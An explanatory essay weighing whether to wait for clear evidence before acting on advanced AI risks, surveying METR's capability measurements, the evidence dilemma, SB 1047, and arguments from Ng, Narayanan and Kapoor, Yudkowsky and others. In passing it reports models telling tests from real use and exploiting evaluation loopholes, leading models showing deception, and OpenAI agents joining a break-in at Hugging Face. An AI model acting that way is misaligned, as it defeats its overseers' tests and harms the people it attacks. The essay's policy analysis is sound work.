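# Whether to wait for clear evidence of advanced AI before acting on its risks, and the case for building the means to stop in advance

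## The question: what acting and waiting mean

Most people who debate when to act on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) agree that the risks deserve attention. They disagree about whether governments and companies should act before anyone can prove the danger or wait until the evidence is clear. But "acting" can mean anything from funding research to banning the training of new systems, and two people who both ask for "clear evidence" may mean quite different things by it.

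### The technology and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of training their successors. These systems can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks, whereas older AI systems each did one job. They increasingly run as agents, which use tools and take many steps toward a goal with little human oversight.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. (Governments requested the report at their 2023 AI safety summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.) Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

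Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. They train a model against a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word of a text, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this target captures only part of what the developers want. The worst outcome in this debate is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

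METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how capable current systems are, the "time horizon". Its researchers record how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),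 reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Earlier the same month, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with human researchers still in charge. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, so it measures progress on tests, and progress in ordinary work may differ.

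### Three kinds of action

Safety research is the least contentious way to act. It takes money and researchers' time, and a funder who changes their mind can stop paying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what AI researchers from around the world agree should be studied. Anyone who wants clearer evidence has a reason to support this work, since much of that evidence will come from it.

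Preparation means building what a later decision would need, including agencies with technical staff, registers of large models, systems for reporting incidents, and a stop mechanism, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development on demand. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists fifteen measures, most of them of this sort. Developers would have to register frontier systems with a government body, disclose how much computing power they use and where, and document any shutdown procedures. The paper's February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions found a partial duty to document shutdown procedures in the European Union, a proposal in Brazil, and neither in Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States.

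Even a complete set of such documents would cover only emergency shutdown, which means turning off a running system. A halt, which means a coordinated stop to the development of new systems, is a larger job because it has to cover many companies and probably several countries at once.

Preparation requires paid staff, paperwork and political effort, and it can be hard to undo. Casper and colleagues consider the objection that reporting duties are a slippery slope, since the information they produce may later support stricter rules or lawsuits. They answer that people would still have to look at the evidence and decide. This answer is fair for registers and incident reports but weaker for a stop mechanism, which gives someone power as well as information. Whoever holds that power could use it badly or too soon.

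Restrictions limit what developers may build or release. A rule might forbid certain uses, cap the size of training runs or, at the extreme, impose a halt. Restrictions have the largest drawbacks, because people wait longer for any benefits of the technology, companies lose revenue, and those that comply fall behind those that do not. A legislature can repeal a restriction but cannot recover the lost time. Leaving developers unrestricted can be just as irreversible, since a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them.

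Because the three differ so much in how burdensome they are and how easily people can undo them, someone can favour waiting on one but not another. Casper and colleagues, for example, distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it through duties such as registration and reporting. They concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

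Casper and colleagues are closer to the people they criticise than the labels suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. It also calls for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, although, as Casper and colleagues complain, it gives regulators no specific role in any of them. The two groups differ over whether the law should require preparation and, on restrictions, mostly over the burden of proof.

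### Three kinds of evidence

"Clear evidence" could mean evidence that very capable AI is near, that it would be dangerous, or that AI has already done harm.

The case that very capable AI is near rests on trends like METR's, and informed people disagree about how to read them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own work. He finds that the length of real research tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His data include little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. His argument therefore does not directly contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned the pace of benchmark gains rather than the length of real tasks.

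The chart also has a statistical problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human about two minutes and those that take about thirty. A model that moves from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore made a much easier jump than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both jumps are tenfold. Equal steps on the chart don't represent equal gains in ability, so it is risky to predict a date from the line.

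Evidence that a system is dangerous is different from evidence that it is capable, since a very capable system could in principle be safe and a mediocre one harmful. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

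People can also disagree because they define loss of control differently. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning a situation with no clear way back. In September the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, used a broader definition. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was discussing that summer's break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, and warned that the attack's eventual end did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents today. Someone who uses the February definition can accept all the facts the panel gives and still deny that loss of control has begun.

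The claim that AI has already done harm is the easiest of the three to establish. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports the Australian prime minister's announcement that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency. But we can infer little about superintelligence from a fraud carried out with a cloned voice, or from a clean safety record. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before its tenth ended in an explosion.

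People often don't distinguish between these meanings. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed a state bill on AI safety, writing that there was little scientific evidence of harm from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons. This could be read as a request for studies showing that the models *could* contribute to such harm, or for a case in which they did, which would mean having no proof until there were casualties. A policy of waiting for clear evidence is incomplete until its supporters say which kind of evidence they are waiting for and which kind of action should wait for it.

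### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built their report around a problem they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say which error is worse and make no policy recommendations.

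Evidence about the risks of AI comes slowly, partly because researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they used and which safety problems came up in training, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose them. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

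Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments place extra duties on developers if training their model took more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since learned to improve their models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed to arrangements that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger protective measures when new evidence of risk appears. Others require developers to present evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference is large when there is little evidence either way, because a developer can proceed under the first kind but must wait under the second.

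The dilemma also looks less severe because policy affects how fast evidence arrives. If governments require incident reports and outside testing, they will know more in two years than if they only wait, which is why Casper and colleagues want the rules that produce evidence to come first. Reporting duties can reveal dangerous behaviour in existing models and harms that companies have kept quiet, but they cannot show how a system that nobody has yet built will behave.

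David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know the effects are coming and still be able to change course. Collingridge argued that these conditions rarely coincide. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

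*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the early ignorance. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have turned it into products, spread it widely and built it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to control. Frontier AI is already part of the way through this process. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, and developers had announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

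The two dilemmas overlap, but Bengio and colleagues fear that early rules will become entrenched, whereas Collingridge feared that the technology would. If both are right, it is worth keeping rules and technology easy to change, whatever the forecast of the danger. Collingridge reasoned this way. He wanted people to develop a technology in small steps and flexible forms, so that they could easily correct mistakes, rather than block it until its makers had proved it safe. Economists would say that he placed a high value on keeping a choice open until more is known, which they call option value. In his late stage, correction was difficult but still possible. Loss of control, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, might leave no room for correction, though whether it is a realistic prospect is disputed.

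### Four answers

People who favor waiting argue that governments should not restrict frontier AI until the evidence is clear, because restrictions based on guesswork do harm and are hard to remove.

Those who would start now expect that clear evidence may come too late to use, or never come in a form that everyone accepts.

A third group would build the means to stop before deciding whether to stop, because the means take time to build and a decision to stop would have little effect without them.

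The remaining answer is to set triggers in advance through if-then commitments, in which companies or governments promise to take a specified protective step if a specified capability or danger appears.

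## The case for waiting until the evidence is clear

People who favor waiting think that nobody yet understands dangerous AI well enough to restrict it sensibly, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. Few of them claim that AI can never become dangerous. The view is more than ten years old, and its supporters' reasons have changed with the technology.

### From Mars to "normal technology"

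Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known analogy for this view in early 2015. He said in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle the planet and fill it up, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Fortune (2016) reported him saying a year later that he did not object to committees studying the risk but did not want to sit on one.

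Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, told worried readers to "relax. Chill" in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He thought they misjudged how far researchers were from building machines with intentions of their own. Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly, though he also praised a proposal to regulate how people deploy it. He expected less capable, merely annoying machines to come first and people to adapt to them, so he did not think a malevolent superintelligence would take anyone by surprise.

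The fullest version of the case today is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. They call it "normal" because they expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, since firms, professions and laws have to change before a new capability has much effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their core argument that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That leaves many points at which to intervene, and they expect this to hold even if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

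In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for waiting for evidence about whether misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation will not tell anyone whether it will happen. They also appeal to the political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

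The asteroid comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers could watch YR4 without moving it, whereas AI companies learn about more advanced systems largely by building them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, also objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author nevertheless thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be right, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

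The US government's reasoning is closer to that critic's than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 committed the government to a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, with the stated aim of American dominance. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, pointed instead to product liability, which also means waiting, since nobody can sue until a product has hurt someone. Later that month the heads of the big AI companies signed a White House accord on safety, but it was only "morally binding", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*.

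### Studying the wrong systems

Ng's point about Mars was partly that safety research done too early will aim at systems unlike the ones that arrive. In 2015 he cited machine translation as evidence. Programs had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different from theirs.

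He was right that a new design was needed, but it took only two years. In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), complains that some sceptics have found further progress implausible at every generation of models since GPT-2.

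The argument for waiting keeps some force despite a bad forecast, because some early work on AI risk imagined the wrong kind of system. In the best-known thought experiment of that period, an AI told to make paperclips takes the order so literally that it seizes the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system with so little common sense would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They concede that leading models have already shown some deception, a different danger from over-literal obedience, but they treat it as an engineering problem.

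Other early work transferred well. Also in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of its movements. Five years later, OpenAI used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. The method transferred because both systems could learn from people's judgements, though they had little else in common.

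This argument for waiting applies more directly to research than the others do. It also applies to any preparation that depends on the design of a future system, such as a test for one particular dangerous ability. It gives no reason to delay reporting systems or a technically competent agency, which are useful whatever kind of AI is developed. Ng no longer uses the argument against research. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, from late 2023, he asked the US Senate to fund government agencies to study catastrophic scenarios and estimate how likely each one is.

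### Rules that come too soon

Regulators have to sort things into categories, and these soon stop fitting a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels hiring "high-risk". The label would cover automated decisions about people's careers, but also software that turns a scanned CV into text. They fear that rules written early will lock products and business models into such categories.

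The strongest historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is encryption. The paper recounts how the US government tried to keep strong encryption away from criminals by controlling exports, proposing back doors and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. These measures were a mistake, since encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, but courts and later administrations undid most of them.

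Early rules may also benefit companies that are already large. Ng told the Senate that big firms hype fears of AI to win licensing and reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought regulating large models made as little sense as regulating powerful electric motors, because the danger lies in how they are used. Suspicion of the companies persists. When their chief executives endorsed restraint in September 2026, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

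California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, tested these objections. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. As preparation, their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have restricted developers by barring them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

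Opponents worried most about models with published weights. Developers cannot control what others do with these models, but the bill would have kept developers responsible for copies that others modified cheaply. Start-ups and academics feared that companies would stop publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many scholars who opposed the bill felt the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its case for the bill rested on premises they did not share.

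Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by cost and size when a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and he asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. In the same message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not arguing that the state should wait for proof of harm. The argument that the bill favoured incumbents is not well supported either, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it and the $100 million threshold exempted nearly all smaller developers. The complaint about published weights was better founded, because small firms do build on models that large firms give away.

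The dispute also made "evidence-based" policy a slogan. Opponents of the bill in Congress had said there was little scientific evidence of catastrophic harm, and Bommasani and his co-authors developed that objection into a policy agenda. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compared this agenda to the way tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s urged governments to wait for firmer science, a delay that protected the companies' sales. An executive at one cigarette maker wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product". Casper and his colleagues add that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent.

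The tobacco case shows how an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but it does not show that the demand is wrong for AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded from a very large body of research that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence on loss of control. The closer parallel is who holds the evidence. Cigarette and oil companies knew more from their own scientists than they told the public, and AI developers now run many of the tests that outsiders depend on.

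In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and others argued that policy should follow the evidence and also help produce it faster, for instance by encouraging testing before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

The worry about premature rules therefore applies mainly to restrictions. It applies somewhat to preparation, because a register needs a definition of what to register and paperwork burdens small firms more than large ones, but it doesn't apply to research.

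### Learning from use

Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, published an essay in December 2026 about hearing a senior government adviser defend waiting. The adviser accepted that some rules would be necessary, but he wanted to let AI spread first and then pass laws against the problems that appeared, such as chatbots that coach people towards suicide. He called this the conservative way because it proceeds by experiment and correction.

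Self-driving cars are the example that best supports waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how American regulators set standards and gathered evidence without writing heavy rules in advance, while companies knew they could lose their licences. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads on safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse record, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause commercial success. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of companies, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, had not yet clearly suffered commercially.

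Kapoor and Narayanan tell a similar story about computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders learned to use these tools on their own systems first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early years of internet worms, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

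Ng expects a benign early sign of one danger. He told the Senate that AI should let rich pharmaceutical companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a poorly funded terrorist design a new pathogen. This is plausible but far from certain, because cures, unlike weapons, have to pass clinical trials.

The history of self-driving cars can also support the other side. California could take away Cruise's licence only because it had required one, and it knew what had happened on the road partly because companies had to report crashes. People can learn from using a technology only if someone has built the means to observe problems and correct them. The argument for learning from use counts against restrictions imposed in advance, but it supports research and most preparation.

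The case for waiting also assumes that harm begins with deployment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, not working for a customer. If a company deploys a system as soon as it gives it tools and a network connection, then deployment starts inside the laboratory, and many of the later chances to intervene disappear.

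The economist Tyler Cowen made a bolder version of the argument in March 2023, on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and thought people should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied within days that Cowen had committed the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". Someone who has no idea what will happen cannot know that the danger is small. An economist at Econlib draws the same lesson from the disagreement among experts. He says that when many distinguished economists take each side of a question in his own field, nobody knows who is right, and if that is also true of AI, "I'm very worried".

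Alexander is right that deep uncertainty does not imply safety, but it does not imply danger either. Cowen could respond that nobody can foresee the results of stopping, which might give China the lead. Since both choices are uncertain, deciding between them requires asking which mistake would be harder to undo.

The adviser had claimed the authority of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, but Littlejohn replies that Burke drew the opposite conclusion from human ignorance. Because it is much easier to break a thing than to put it back together, the innovator has to make the case. Littlejohn traces this rule about the burden of proof to the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker, who told the Puritan reformers of his day that they must take the role of the plaintiff. Companies can patch software after releasing it, but "we are the AI labs", Littlejohn writes,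 and society does not accept patches so easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a rule, which puts the burden of proof on the state that restricts. The two rules conflict only if just one party can count as the innovator. A company that releases a new kind of mind-like machine is changing settled arrangements, and so is a government that claims new powers over what people may build. A consistent follower of Burke would ask both to justify themselves. Littlejohn himself asks only for a slower pace, so that laws and customs have time to adjust, because he thinks the race will flatten anyone who simply shouts "stop".

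### Speculative harms and present ones

Ng also objected on political grounds. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said that talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash the more serious problem of people losing their jobs. In his Senate statement, he wrote that Congress has limited time for AI and that fears of catastrophe may distract it from products that are already risky.

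Ng also tried to show how small the catastrophic risk might be. He broke human extinction by AI into three steps and gave each a probability over the next century: a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone (0.1%), other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it (1%), and the rogue system gains the means to succeed (1%). Multiplying these gives one in ten million. He called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable.

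Multiplying these probabilities works only if each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened. If one system goes rogue because the usual training methods are flawed, rival systems trained by the same methods may well share the flaw. Raising the second figure from 1% to 50% makes the result fifty times larger, or one in 200,000. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. All were OpenAI's, so the episode is little evidence of whether rivals would have stopped them, but it does suggest that AI systems will not reliably police one another. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole method, arguing that there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their objection applies to Ng's tiny figure as much as to the large ones that alarm other people.

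Attention can go to the wrong risks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people predicted a wave of AI election manipulation that did not happen, while AI companions and chatbots that feed their users' delusions surprised most observers. But both were near-term harms, so if attention to one crowded out attention to the other, concern about superintelligence was not the cause.

There is little direct evidence that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The participants were members of the public, who, unlike legislators, do not have to divide limited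 hearing time between issues. Yet American state lawmakers introduced some 700 bills related to AI in the year of SB 1047. By September 2026 the two kinds of worry seemed to reinforce each other. In ChinaTalk's discussion, the writer Jasmine Sun described a public already angry about data centres allying with people who feared out-of-control agents.

In principle the complaint applies to every kind of action, because research, preparation and restriction all use money or political attention. It is weakest against measures that serve both purposes, such as a single incident register that can record a chatbot encouraging suicide and an agent breaking out of a test.

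### What supporters of waiting would do meanwhile

Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build what they call resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their list includes early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They call such measures "no regret" because they would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find flaws in their software.

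Governments have done little to build resilience, as the two authors acknowledge. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone against a few companies. As of May 2026, the authors had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Without that preparation, their policy amounts to just waiting, which they do not defend.

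They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who may have powerful AI. They argue that it concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and that it fails as soon as a model leaks or someone finds a cheaper way to train one. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They want anyone who proposes such a measure to say how far it would go, including whether it would cover published weights or the movement of researchers between countries.

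These objections apply much more to a stop mechanism than to an incident register. A stop mechanism would need central control over the computing that AI companies use, and a stop would burden companies that had done no harm.

Narayanan has nevertheless come closer to naming a point at which to act. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is now led by AI. Narayanan saw no sign in them of an imminent leap to superintelligence, because people still do the tasks that are hard to specify. He called this human bottleneck essential to staying in control. He thinks control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without people, and he considers such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing-power thresholds.

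Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will try to measure progress towards such a loop. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. A rule against closing the loop would resemble an if-then commitment. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need access to the companies' research and the power to halt it.

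## The case for starting before the evidence is clear

Narayanan's closed loop gives the policy of waiting a stated end point, which that policy usually lacks. People who want to start now think a promise to act later means little without one, and they doubt that anyone will recognise the right moment early enough to use it. Their main arguments date from 2017 and concerned safety research, the least contentious way to act, so those arguments don't automatically justify preparation or restrictions.

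### Aliens in thirty years

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the arrival of advanced AI to that of a superior alien civilisation. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), as TIME retells it, the aliens email humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." They get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

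Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already used a version of Russell's example in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). If astronomers spotted a spaceship due in thirty years, he wrote, people would start thinking about it today. He argued that anyone who proposed to wait should have to produce a schedule of what they would do and how long before the landing they would start. Someone without a schedule, in his view, was just procrastinating and probably had not looked hard for things to do now.

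Such a schedule is easy to draw up when the date is known. If the ship lands in thirty years and a defence takes eight years to build, work has to begin by year twenty-two, or sooner to allow for mistakes. But AI has no known arrival date, and people are building it themselves. The uncertainty makes it less sensible to spend heavily now. It also means that a planner who wants to wait has no date to count back from, and must decide how large a chance of being late is acceptable.

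Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, estimates that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years (*Broad Timelines*, 2026, an essay for the research group Forethought). He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. If he is right, a safeguard that takes five years to build has about a one in five chance of coming too late even if work starts today, and the chance rises with each year of delay.

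People who want to start now also need a schedule, because they have to name work that will still be useful when advanced AI arrives.

### Why the right moment is hard to see

Russell's point was the first of five reasons Yudkowsky gave for not waiting. The other four are about forecasting.

He argued that big inventions often look decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the inventors. "Fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and an inventor can feel that way whether success is fifty years away or two. With hindsight we know which signs mattered, but people at the time saw many signs and did not know which to believe.

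Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, shows in a comment below the essay that this can happen even to a perfect forecaster. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, you should expect to need twenty more, even when the next roll will be a 1. Suppose also that a safeguard takes five rolls to build. Whenever you start, there is a 23% chance that the 1 comes up during those five rolls. You learn nothing about when the 1 will come by waiting, so if you will need the safeguard, delaying it doesn't improve your timing.

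Yudkowsky's next reason was that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. When the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago, physicists outside the project probably still thought one was decades away. So an AI researcher who cannot see how to build AGI has only weak evidence that the leading laboratory can't. Later events have supported this reason, since outsiders got an independent estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up only when METR investigated the company.

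He also pointed out that tools improve. He had asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, though he did not know how qualified the respondents were. Engineers at the frontier always work on what is barely possible, so their work always feels hard, but that feeling is weak evidence of what their successors will find hard.

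Finally, Yudkowsky suspected that most confident forecasts of a distant AGI rested on no model. At a conference he had asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they offered two tentative answers: emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, using a robot, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%. Language models passed 90% in 2019, shortly after the two years ran out, so the panellist who gave that answer was narrowly right. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should be able to list many things it will still be unable to do in two.

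Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that no sign of AGI would convince everyone, and that people who said "later" would keep saying it. He had learned this from MIRI's early fundraising, where donors who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give next year when the year came. He suggested that anyone who intended to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they could devise at the time, and publish it even if it was bad.

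### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi said

Yudkowsky's historical cases hold up less well than his reasoning. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but flew two years later. The evidence is Wright's own confession in 1908, quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Wright was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, perhaps made when he was discouraged.

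People close to the invention of the airplane predicted both slower and faster progress than occurred. In a January 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. But Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre in France that same month, and Louis Blériot flew across the Channel the next year. In the same letter, Wright also mocked three French rivals who had predicted that France would surpass the brothers within three months, which still had not happened two years later.

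In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times* as quoted by Today in Science History. Yudkowsky says Rutherford was dismissing energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford's laboratory split atoms by firing protons at them, which used far more energy than it released, and he was right about that method. He was wrong to generalise from the tools he had, so the case still supports Yudkowsky's point about tools.

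The remark was not a slip, because *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, already described him as doubting that people could tame the atom. But it may not have been his whole view, as Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he also feared people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace.

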